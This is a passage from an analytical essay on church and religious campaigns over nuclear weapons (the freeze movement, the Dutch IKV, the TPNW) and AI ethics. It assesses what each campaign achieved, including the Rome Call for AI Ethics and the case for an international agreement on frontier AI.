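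The wider movement has a better claim to have influenced the administration. Knopf concludes that the movement led it to begin talks with the Soviet Union earlier than planned and to speed up work on its own proposals. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner similarly argues that officials adapted their arms control policy to the public mood even while they fought the freeze in Congress. He quotes the conservative campaigner Terry Dolan's complaint that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", but thinks Dolan exaggerated.

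Knopf found much less influence on what the governments negotiated. The United States never adopted a freeze, and public pressure had fairly little effect on the details once serious talks began. Knopf took part in the freeze campaign as a student, which might have inclined him to overrate it, so his finding that it failed to win its main demand is more credible.

His doctoral dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, identifies four ways a movement can affect arms control. It can threaten politicians with the loss of votes. It can break up the agreement among prominent people that a president relies on, or change which side has a majority in Congress. It can supply ideas that some officials find useful. Or it can give a foreign government, particularly the Soviet government, an opening to appeal to the public.

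The bishops probably mattered most in breaking up the consensus among prominent people. Nearly 300 Catholic bishops were hard to dismiss as radicals, and their objections made it more respectable to doubt the president's nuclear policy. This is a reasonable inference from how hard officials tried to persuade them. However, Knopf's findings are about the movement as a whole and do not show how much weaker it would have been without the churches.

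Other explanations give the movement less credit. European leaders were asking for talks anyway. Reagan may also have disliked nuclear weapons more than his early policies suggested, though Knopf thinks the freeze movement helped bring this feeling out. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the arms reductions of the Reagan and Bush years served American military primacy. If so, the United States wanted cuts that would leave it stronger relative to the Soviet Union, whereas the freeze would have stopped the new American weapons Reagan was relying on.

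These explanations are compatible. A president who wants favourable cuts may still begin talks sooner because voters are frightened. Peterson describes advisers who considered stressing Reagan's support for the idea of a freeze and presenting him as a peacemaker, which suggests that part of the change was in presentation. The freeze movement changed what the administration said and brought arms talks forward on its agenda. The churches share credit for that result with many secular groups, and the Catholic bishops deserve only a small part of it because they adopted their letter after the talks had begun.

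### A single demand in the Netherlands

Dutch churches began earlier. In 1966 the Protestant and Catholic churches founded their own organisation, the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV in Dutch), according to Jim and Nancy Forest's *Hollanditis* (2019), a sympathetic account of the movement. The council held a Peace Week every year, which for many people was their first contact with questions of war and peace.

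By 1972 the Inter-Church Peace Council was criticising nuclear deterrence and suggesting that the Netherlands take a step on its own. But it was also working on many other subjects, including human rights and aid to poor countries. The Wilson Center's *The Inter-Church Peace Council and the Nuclear Arms Race* uses the council's archive to trace how it chose a single demand. Its leaders were disappointed with the 1976 Peace Week, and some members had complained for years that the council talked too much and did too little.

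In March 1977 Ben ter Veer, chairman of the Interchurch Peace Council, drafted a plan for a multi-year campaign. The council's *Concept Peace Week and Peace Paper 1977* demanded that the Netherlands openly remove all nuclear weapons from its soil. Ter Veer argued that the risk was limited and that other countries might learn from the result. The campaign's slogan was "Help rid the world of nuclear weapons, beginning with the Netherlands".

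The demand was easy to understand, and the Dutch government could meet it without waiting for Moscow or Washington to sign anything. The council took it to the public through local branches and church communities. Although the new campaign was meant to reach ordinary people instead of the policy elite, academics wrote papers for the council, and officials at the foreign and defence ministries talked to its leaders.

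Its chance to influence a decision came in December 1979. NATO planned to put 572 new American medium-range missiles in five European countries in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles, while also offering the Soviet Union talks. The Dutch share was 48 cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft.

| Date | What the Netherlands decided |
|---|---|
| December 1979 | The government endorsed NATO's plan but put off for two years any decision on taking its own 48 missiles |
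| December 1981 | It postponed the decision again, because American–Soviet talks had only just begun |
| June 1984 | It delayed once more, but promised to take the missiles if the Soviet Union deployed more than 378 SS-20s |
| November 1985 | It agreed to take the missiles in 1988 |
| February 1986 | Parliament gave final approval by 79 votes to 70 |

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate this whole class of missiles, and the 48 never arrived.

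During these delays the council and its allies held mass demonstrations. *Voordat de bom valt* (Peer, 2022), a master's thesis on the Dutch press, reports that the council organised a demonstration of 400,000 people in Amsterdam in 1981. On 29 October 1983 about 550,000 people marched against the missiles in The Hague, this time under a coalition that included the council, the Catholic group Pax Christi and a trade union federation. A petition in 1985 collected nearly three million signatures.

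### Why the Dutch government hesitated

The Dutch case gives the strongest evidence that religious pressure changed a state's actions, because the government's own papers show whose votes it feared losing. The Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision* presents letters and meeting records from 1979. Prime Minister Dries van Agt led a coalition of his own Christian Democrats and the conservatives. If he had accepted the missiles unconditionally, a sizeable number of Christian Democrats in parliament would have rebelled and the coalition would have fallen. Opinion polls suggested that a left-wing government more critical of NATO would replace it.

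These members of parliament were gatekeepers, people whose consent a policy needs. Their party drew much of its support from the Protestant and Catholic communities that had founded the council, so they had unusual reason to listen to it. The council's leaders understood this. A hostile Dutch account in DBNL, a digital library of Dutch literature, says the council concentrated on the Christian Democrats as the "soft centre" of politics. Council members went to political meetings, not always saying who they were, and questioned politicians about the missiles.

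Their pressure lasted for years. In early 1984, Time's *Ruud Shock* reported that the party's left wing, influenced by the council and by wider European pacifism, was ready to defect. A NATO diplomat feared that Van Agt's successor, Ruud Lubbers, would lose a vote on the missiles if parliament held it then.

Van Agt tried to change NATO's plan before he settled for delay. In 1979 his government argued for half the number of missiles, and later for deciding on production and deployment separately. The allies refused both requests but took some account of Dutch concerns, and President Carter promised to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe. In December Van Agt toured allied capitals to explain his compromise, and told Margaret Thatcher that a "mass psychotic movement" was washing over his country.

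Delay therefore caused diplomatic trouble, and so did the terms on which the Dutch finally accepted the missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Cut 6 Nuclear War Roles to Just 2* reported Lubbers as saying that, in exchange, the Dutch armed forces would prepare for two wartime nuclear roles instead of six. NATO's defence ministers were "profoundly unhappy", according to an official quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Netherlands criticised over nuclear reduction*. But the air force was to drop two of its roles only when the cruise missiles arrived, so this part of the decision is better evidence that formal policy changed than that conduct did.

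A comparison with the other four countries also supports the claim of influence. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium had all begun to receive their missiles by February 1986, when the Dutch parliament was still approving the treaty with the United States, according to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Those countries also had large peace movements, but the Netherlands differed in having a church organisation with a single demand, years of preparation and close links to a divided governing party.

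The Dutch case also differed in that coalitions were fragile, and the historian Walter Laqueur blamed the opposition partly on an old Dutch tradition of neutrality. Many people already distrusted new nuclear weapons before the missile plan appeared. In 1977 and 1978 the Dutch communist party, not the churches, had organised the mass protests against the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. Several ministers also shared the public's doubts about the missiles. The council gave these worries an organisation and a clear demand, but did not create all of them.

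### What the delay was worth

The council wanted every nuclear weapon out of the country, but the government kept the older ones and agreed to take new ones. Lubbers's condition of June 1984 cleverly moved responsibility to Moscow. The Dutch would not have to take any new missiles if the Soviet Union stopped adding its own, and wavering Christian Democrats could blame the Soviet Union if it continued. Cohen (1984) describes how Lubbers defended the plan in parliament through 13 June and into the early hours of 14 June, presenting his party as the sensible centre between the uncompromising left and conservatives who cared too little about arms control.

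By November 1985, NATO counted 441 Soviet missiles, above the limit of 378, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan*. Lubbers then accepted deployment, as he had promised. The demonstrations and the petition could not prevent this, because most of the people who signed or marched were not the members of parliament whose votes he still needed.

If the Dutch had agreed in 1979, the missiles would probably have arrived before the 1987 treaty, as they did in the other four countries. The treaty would then have removed them. The council and its allies can therefore claim to have helped keep 48 missiles, about 8 per cent of NATO's planned total, out of the Netherlands for a few years. Knopf has argued that European protests also helped bring about the 1987 treaty. A supporter of NATO's plan could reply that the Soviet Union agreed to give up its missiles only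 because other European countries had accepted American ones.

The Dutch government briefly reached the fourth level of change. From 1979 to 1985 it held back from a commitment that its allies were urging on it, and it lost some of their trust as a result. It then formally made the commitment.

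## Campaigning for a treaty: the ban on nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, Dutch churches pressed a government that had a decision to make about nuclear weapons. Thirty years later, the campaigners behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bypassed the nuclear-armed governments and asked other states to outlaw the weapons first, hoping this would make them harder to defend. Churches and Buddhist groups campaigned for the treaty, and the Holy See helped negotiate it. About half the world's states have now signed or joined the treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has.

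### The plan

The campaign had four steps:

1. Recast nuclear weapons as a humanitarian matter. Arms negotiators usually discuss warheads as part of a balance between rivals, which leaves other countries with little to say. Anyone can discuss what a warhead would do to hospitals, crops and survivors.
2. Gather the willing states in meetings where no government has a veto.
3. Write a ban without waiting for the nuclear powers.
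4. Use the ban to stigmatise possession, so that owning the weapons becomes shameful even if nobody fires them.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the TPNW places no legal duty on Russia or the United States. Campaigners expected it to influence them indirectly. A bank might refuse to lend to a company that makes banned weapons, or a member of parliament in an allied country might ask why the country hosted foreign warheads. During the negotiations, Acheson (2017) argued in *Affecting operations*, a campaigner's daily bulletin, that a preamble rejecting the weapons as inherently immoral would provide a basis for strong prohibitions. These could then affect how states organise and run their nuclear programmes.

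The 1997 land mine treaty was an encouraging precedent, since the United States, Russia and China had stayed out of it too. But the nuclear campaign lacked the early support from producers that France and Britain had given the land mine campaign.

### Recasting the question, 2010 to 2014

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. In 2010 the treaty's members acknowledged for the first time the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of the weapons, as Archbishop Bernardito Auza recalled in *The Holy See on the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Norway held a conference on those consequences in 2013. Mexico held a second in February 2014, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December.

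The Red Cross gave these meetings much of their authority. Its staff would have to treat the wounded, and it had concluded that no organisation could cope after a nuclear attack. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described what had happened to them.

The Holy See made its main contribution in Vienna, where 158 countries met and the United States and Britain attended for the first time, according to Catholic News Agency. The Holy See's study paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, condemned the use of nuclear weapons and also affirmed "the immorality of their possession", three years before Pope Francis himself condemned possession. The IHM Sisters' *Catholic Morality and Nuclear Abolition* (2015) reproduces the passage.

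Much of the paper was about broken promises. Auza (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza*, explained its premise that a disarmament treaty is a moral as well as a legal commitment, because it rests on trust between states. If the nuclear powers do not keep their side of the NPT, other countries will eventually stop keeping theirs. The paper also objected to the NPT's inequality and to the money that nuclear weapons divert from the poor.

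At the conference, Tomasi (2014), in *Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference*, asked why some states needed a particular weapon for their security when others had to manage without it. The British delegation, however, did not consider a complete ban viable and said one would endanger political stability, according to National Catholic Register's *Holy See Renews Call for Nuclear Disarmament*.

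The Holy See released its paper after two of the three conferences had taken place, so the paper cannot have started the humanitarian initiative. Tomasi called the initiative a "new hope" and credited a partnership of states, civil society, the Red Cross and the United Nations.

### Gathering the willing

Austria ended the Vienna conference by promising to work to fill the "legal gap" that left nuclear weapons without a ban. Other states adopted this promise as the Humanitarian Pledge. Welty and Frerichs, who worked on disarmament for the World Council of Churches, described the process the council supported as "open to all and block-able by none". That was its advantage over the NPT's conferences, where one government can prevent agreement.

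The World Council of Churches had backed a ban in 2013, a year before the Holy See's paper. The Council says its supporters were lobbying governments on five continents by 2017. It was also a partner in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which had more than 400 partner organisations by then, according to Independent Catholic News' *Churches worldwide welcome treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Pax Christi, Quaker groups and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist association that began in Japan, also belonged to ICAN, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

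Soka Gakkai took a lead in drafting an interfaith statement for the NPT's 2015 review conference, according to Religion News Service (2015). Many more followed, and 53 groups and individuals endorsed the eleventh in the series, according to Religion News Service's *Faith communities call for the elimination of nuclear weapons at NPT PrepCom*. A statement to the TPNW's members in November 2023 had 115 signatories, according to Shepparton Interfaith's *Joint Interfaith Statement* (2023), and one in December 2026 had 70, according to Catholic Culture's *Catholic organizations, religious orders sign interfaith appeal against nuclear weapons*. These statements show that religious groups stayed interested for more than a decade, but not that any government changed its position.

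The Dutch group PAX has a better claim to have influenced a government. It grew out of the Dutch branch of Pax Christi and the Interchurch Peace Council, which had campaigned against cruise missiles. In 2015 PAX, a Dutch bank and the Dutch Red Cross collected more than 45,000 signatures for a national ban, enough to force a debate in parliament. Members then voted to urge the government to support talks on a treaty, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part.

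### Writing the ban

In late 2016 the UN General Assembly authorised negotiations through a resolution led by Austria, Mexico, Brazil, Ireland, Nigeria and South Africa. Christiansen (2017), in *In Its First-ever U.N. Vote, the Holy See Says ‘No’*, reports that more than 130 states attended the opening session in March 2017 and that all nine nuclear powers stayed away. The Holy See is usually an observer at the United Nations, but it had a vote at this conference.

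The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. PAX had helped change its government's agenda by getting it to attend the negotiations, but could not get it to accept the ban. The treaty forbids members to host another state's nuclear weapons, so joining would have required the Netherlands to give up the American ones on its soil.

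The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September, the day it opened for signature. Ratifying so early set an example but required the Holy See to give up nothing, since it has no nuclear weapons and does not rely on an ally's for protection.

It is harder to establish how much the Holy See shaped the text. *Intervention of H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza* (Auza, 2017) listed seven ethical and humanitarian elements that the Holy See wanted negotiators to consider. The final preamble refers to the "ethical imperatives" of disarmament, but that phrase could have entered the treaty without the Holy See's influence, since South Africa had sponsored a General Assembly resolution with "ethical imperatives" in its title in 2015.

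A second apparent match is even weaker. In *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza* (September 2017), Auza welcomed a line in the treaty's preamble about maintaining peace with the least diversion of resources to armaments, a favourite theme of the popes. The line comes almost word for word from the UN Charter of 1945. It also mentions peace and security, which the Dutch delegate had complained in June were missing from the draft, according to UN records. The Netherlands, the only state to vote against the treaty, may have had as much to do with the line as the Holy See.

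Many others contributed to the preamble. Delegates proposed about three dozen new paragraphs for it, according to the United Nations. The Japan Times (2017) reported that drafters kept a reference to survivors of the atomic bombings and added one to indigenous peoples harmed by nuclear activities. The final text recognises "religious leaders" for their efforts, along with the Red Cross, parliamentarians, academics, survivors and others, which seems to give religious leaders about the right share of the credit.

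Some Catholic observers rate the Holy See's role more highly. The Berkley Center's *Harnessing the Power of Faith to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons* says it played a very important role in the negotiations. The centre belongs to Georgetown, a Jesuit university, and Christiansen (2018) wrote *The Vatican and the Ban Treaty* as a former adviser to the Vatican delegation, so both sources are well informed but not disinterested. Christiansen's 2017 article gave most of the credit for getting past deadlocks to Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, who presided over the negotiations, to Latin American ambassadors and to South Africa's Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko.

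The treaty would probably exist without the Holy See, which cast one of the 122 votes for it. It is much harder to imagine without Austria and Mexico, which held the conferences and sponsored the resolution, or without ICAN, which kept the campaign going between meetings. Some of ICAN's members were religious groups, so they deserve some of the credit for its work.

### Where the treaty stands

Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify the treaty in October 2020, and it entered into force 90 days later, on 22 January 2021, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that 99 states, a majority of the world's countries, had signed or joined by September 2025. Tonga's accession then brought the total to 100, of which 75 are full parties and 25 have signed without ratifying, by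 ICAN's count in The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*.

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they rejected the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and called on all other states to join, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports.

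The TPNW has comfortably passed the threshold of one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm cascade, but it has not started a cascade among the states that matter most. The hundred governments that have promised not to own nuclear weapons had none when they made the promise.

### Whether stigma works

If the strategy works, it should first affect institutions that are easier to influence than a nuclear command, such as banks and the parliaments of allied countries.

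Nuclear divestment means selling shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, or refusing to lend to them. PAX has encouraged it for years by publishing lists of these companies' investors. In January 2018, six months after the treaty vote in New York, the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies. It said that changes in society, including at the international level, had made nuclear weapons incompatible with its investment policy. The timing and the explanation suggest that the treaty may have influenced ABP's decision.

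However, Norway's state pension fund started excluding makers of nuclear weapons in 2006, eleven years before the treaty existed, and Norway has never joined it. Investors can evidently decide to divest without a ban. Divestment also puts limited pressure on the companies, because governments pay for the weapons and other investors can buy the shares.

Religious institutions have been slow to apply the stigma against nuclear weapons to their own investments. More than two years after the Holy See ratified the treaty, Ahern (2020) was still urging American Catholic institutions, in *Unlocking the Catholic Potential for Nuclear Disarmament*, to add nuclear weapons to the investments they avoid. The bishops had already told them not to invest in weapons "inconsistent with Catholic teaching". A campaign to shame banks is less convincing when Catholic colleges may own shares in the same weapons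 companies.

Allied governments have mostly backed away from the treaty when joining might have meant giving something up. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members but not to the third, in March 2025. Australia's Labor Party committed in 2018 to joining and has governed since 2022, yet Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists the country as undecided.

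In Japan, whose people have the most reason to support a ban, part of the debate is moving away from one. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From Banning Nuclear Weapons to Abolishing Them"), describes proposals to revise the country's long-standing non-nuclear principles so that the United States could bring nuclear weapons in.

The nuclear powers have not disarmed either. In April 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the number of warheads was rising "for the first time in decades", according to Catholic Review. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's build-up and the collapse of older arms agreements explain the increase much better than anything the TPNW did. But a stigma strong enough to restrain these governments should have had a visible effect by now, and none has appeared.

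The Associated Press reported in October 2020 that, as the treaty approached fifty ratifications, the United States had written to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. This is some evidence that the treaty bothers nuclear-armed states, since officials seldom lobby against a document they consider harmless. But concern about moral criticism did not lead the United States to change its policy, just as it had not when the Reagan administration courted the Catholic bishops.

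The treaty has therefore changed what many governments say and discuss. It has changed formal policy among states without nuclear weapons and perhaps at a few funds, but no nuclear power has given anything up because of it.

### The critics and the reply

Critics of the treaty say that it cannot work because it ignores the reasons states have nuclear weapons. The Holy See partly agrees. Auza said in his September 2017 statement that no nuclear power would disarm unless it was assured that it would not then face an imbalance of conventional forces, and that countries protected by an ally's nuclear weapons needed reassurance too. He concluded that general disarmament had to accompany nuclear disarmament. This position is honest, but it makes the goal much more distant, since nobody is close to a treaty on general disarmament.

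Critics also say the TPNW divides the NPT's members and weakens the one agreement that binds the five recognised nuclear powers. Auza answered that the ban helps to fulfil the disarmament promise those powers made in the NPT. The NPT's review conference failed in 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this to disputes among members. Half a year later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the members still split over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. For the charge to hold, critics would need to show that the TPNW made these disputes worse.

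The objection about democracies is harder to answer. Stigma depends on newspapers, shareholders, opposition parties and churches that are free to criticise the state. Britain and France have these, while North Korea has none and Russia and China tightly restrict them. Clergy from Russia's largest church bless the country's nuclear missiles. If the campaign succeeded only where campaigning is legal, it would disarm democracies but not their rivals.

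Melissa Parke, who directs ICAN, replies in The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board* that the states that keep or endorse nuclear weapons are a shrinking minority with "no right" to endanger everyone else. Her supporters can add that the treaty sets the same rule for Moscow as for Washington, and that pressure can come from other governments as well as from citizens. Asia has five of the nine nuclear powers, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 33 of the region's 45 states as parties, signatories or other supporters. But China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all still oppose the treaty, despite its wide support in the region. The reply shows that the rule is fair, but not that nuclear states face equal pressure to accept it.

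Advocates also ask for patience, and the history of women's suffrage gives them a reason to. But unless they say what should happen along the way, they can explain away any result by saying that stigma needs more time. A reasonable early sign would be a NATO member joining the treaty, or a country that hosts American warheads sending them home and citing the treaty. Neither has happened in the nine years since the vote.

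### The same choice for AI

The coalition behind the ban has begun to address AI. At the 2026 review conference, Austria, Mexico and ICAN held an event on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, according to ICAN. Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026) reports that the Holy See's delegate cited *Magnifica Humanitas* and warned that the "speed, opacity and unpredictability" of such systems leave less time for human control. The states with nuclear command systems had still not joined the treaty.

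Anyone who wants a treaty on frontier AI faces a similar problem, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Willing states could write a strict agreement without those two countries or accept a weaker one that both would sign.

The 1963 test ban is a good argument for including the countries that host the technology. The three governments that signed that modest treaty stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A hundred governments have since endorsed a complete ban on nuclear weapons, but it has not removed any warheads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes its opening commitment from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes nuclear powers. Under the draft, only members could own AI chips or chip-making capacity that might lead to superintelligence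 if left unsupervised. A group of states without such chips could not enforce that rule against the countries that have them.

A bargain with the hosts also has dangers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that an agreement led by a club of advanced states could entrench global inequality. It also notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. States did agree to the NPT, but Auza complained in 2015 that its supposedly temporary privileges for nuclear powers had become a permanent class structure. Religious bodies that helped negotiate a similar deal for AI could end up defending the privileges of a few companies.

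The hosts may not sign even a weak agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to join may depend on the gap between the leader and the next country, and assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The leader would not want to give up its advantage, and the follower would not want an agreement that kept it in second place. The paper also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they don't, churches could do the most good by persuading them that the danger is real, before anyone drafts a treaty.

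A treaty that only willing countries join could have more force over AI than the ban has had over nuclear weapons, if it included the countries that supply AI developers. The Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot do without, Japan provides essential materials and equipment, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. These countries could slow frontier AI even though they host none of the leading companies. But all three rely on the United States for their defence and have refused to join the nuclear ban.

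## Asking companies to sign a pledge: the Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. The Call is a pledge, which is easier to secure than a treaty because companies can sign it without governments having to agree. Five large technology companies have since signed, along with leaders of many religions. Most frontier developers have not, and there is little evidence that signing changed what any company did.

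### What the signers agreed to

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long and covers three "impact areas":

- Ethics. AI should serve people and the environment and should never exploit anyone. People should know when they are dealing with a machine.
- Education. Schools should teach about AI across the humanities and sciences, and elderly and disabled people should have the chance to keep learning.
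- Rights. New regulation should cover technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. Signers should also consider a "duty of explanation", so that people can learn the logic behind a computer's decision about them.

The text ends with six principles, which the Rome Call website gives in a shorter form. The two versions differ in places.

| Principle | Text of February 2020 | Website |
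|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
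| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | The same |
| Security and privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same |

The website is stricter than the 2020 text about transparency, responsibility and what signing means. On the website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. In the 2020 text, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote them, so a company accused of breaking its word could fairly answer that the text did not commit it to following the principles.

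The Rome Call also has a modest rank within the Church. AI and Faith, an interfaith group, says that leading experts wrote it and Church leaders submitted it to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval. It is not even an official document of the Academy.

### Who has signed and who has not

Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation ministry signed with the Academy on the first day. In April 2021 Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation to spread the pledge. According to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), eight universities signed in October 2022 at a summit in Indiana that the Academy organised with IBM and the University of Notre Dame.

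On 10 January 2023, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and a representative of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim body, signed the Rome Call at the Vatican alongside the Academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. Francis told them it was "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, *The life and future of a human being*, 2023). His demand went further than the Rome Call, since none of its six principles forbids a company to let software decide who gets a loan or a job.

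The next large ceremony took place in July 2024 in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose as a symbol of what destructive technology can do. Leaders from eleven religions took part, including Buddhists, Hindus, Sikhs and Bahá'ís, and the pledge gained sixteen new signatories. The event also produced the Hiroshima Appeal, which called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, and the Hiroshima Addendum, which applied the six principles to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

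The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) called the Rome Call "representative of most people on the planet", on the grounds that 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions had signed. Very few of those people can have heard of it, when most American Catholics did not even know of their own bishops' letter on nuclear weapons.

Companies have joined more slowly. Cisco, which makes network equipment, signed in April 2024, and the chip designer Qualcomm followed in June 2025. The business software company Salesforce signed that October. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the technology leaders that had already signed. The Roya Institute (2026), a human rights organisation, joined in January 2026.

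Of these companies, only Microsoft belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, at the end of 2024. The other five members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. As of 5 December 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation had not announced a signature from any of them or from Elon Musk's xAI, and the companies have not explained why. OpenAI and Anthropic do talk to religious bodies. Both attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026).

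### A promise to report, with nobody to check it

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* requires organisations that want to join to make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the pledge to their partners, publicise it and report on what they have done. The foundation does not say when the reports are due or what they should contain. It names no auditor and no procedure for removing a company that breaks the principles.

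The foundation's own report for October 2022 to October 2023 lists the signing ceremonies, the Indiana summit, a set of promotional videos and the appointment of its scientific director, the priest Paolo Benanti, to a UN advisory body. It includes nothing about what Microsoft, IBM or any other signer did to apply the principles. The companies may report to the foundation in private, but the public can't use private reports to hold them to the pledge.

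Removing a signer would be awkward in any case. If the foundation expelled Microsoft, the Rome Call would lose its only leading frontier developer.

When admitting signers, the foundation looks for organisations that have already shown "through concrete actions" that they want to invest in AI ethics, and that have done nothing incompatible with the principles. This protects the Vatican from embarrassment, but a company that meets those conditions has little left to change. So even if signers behaved better than other companies, the pledge might not be the reason.

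### What would break a principle

The Rome Call means little as a norm if nothing a company does could break it, and for transparency, that depends on which wording applies. The version on the website requires that everyone be able to understand an AI system. Frontier models contain billions of numbers adjusted during training, and even their developers cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, so under this wording Microsoft breaks the pledge whenever it sells one of these models. The signed text requires only that systems be explainable "in principle", and it is hard to think of anything that would break that requirement.

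On the day of the signing, Kahn noted that the document did not specify whether an algorithm had to be explainable to its creators, its users, the people it affected or all of them. He also reported that some AI researchers worried a strict rule would delay useful systems in medicine, where an accurate but opaque program might save lives.

The "duty of explanation" can be read in a more workable way. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to refuse someone a mortgage, and neither the bank nor the system's supplier can tell the applicant which facts counted against them. That would clearly breach the duty, and an outsider could establish this by asking the bank and the supplier. But the signers agreed only that it was essential to "consider" such a duty.

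The impartiality principle has the opposite problem, because almost everyone would violate it on a strict reading. The Rome Call's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and includes language as well as race and sex. A chatbot that answers less accurately in Yoruba than in English would therefore break the principle, as would the biased face analysis tool that IBM sold before it signed the Call.

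To make this usable, someone would have to decide what to measure and how large a gap is too large. A lending system can make the same proportion of mistakes for two groups and still refuse one of them twice as often. People would disagree about whether that is bias, and the Rome Call does not settle it.

The *Hiroshima Addendum*, published by Religions for Peace Japan, is more specific. Under it, transparency means that every user can immediately recognise what a machine has generated. A company would break this rule if it released an image generator that didn't visibly label its pictures, and anyone with an account could check.

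### What Microsoft and IBM did after signing

Both companies had begun work on AI ethics before 2020. IBM dates its Principles for Trust and Transparency to 2018. According to Kahn, Microsoft had said by the day of the signing it would never sell facial recognition for government surveillance. It had also just won a contract to run much of the American military's computing, though the Pentagon later cancelled it. Kahn thought some of this work, such as targeted killing by drones, might not fit the Vatican's principles.

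A news release from FAO (2021) on the Rome Call's first anniversary quotes both companies. Brad Smith of Microsoft said that the Rome Call would become even more important and that it helped to promote a conversation about AI and society, but he did not name any product or policy that Microsoft had changed. Dario Gil of IBM listed a central governance system, risk assessments, training and free software tools, but he described them as part of IBM's general work on ethics and did not say that the pledge had led to any of them.

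In 2022 Smith promoted the Rome Call in three videos on his social media accounts. IBM said more when it reaffirmed its commitment after the Hiroshima event in 2024. It mentioned its internal AI Ethics Board and said that researchers at Stanford had recognised its Granite language model as one of the most transparent major models. It again traced both to its own 2018 principles. IBM had good reason to credit its hosts in Hiroshima, so the fact that it didn't suggests that the Rome Call was not behind either one.

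Later signers have also linked the pledge to beliefs or commitments they already had. When Cisco joined, Paglia himself spoke of combining the pledge with the company's "already present corporate commitment", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said the principles agreed with what the company already believed. Salesforce said it was deepening a commitment it already had.

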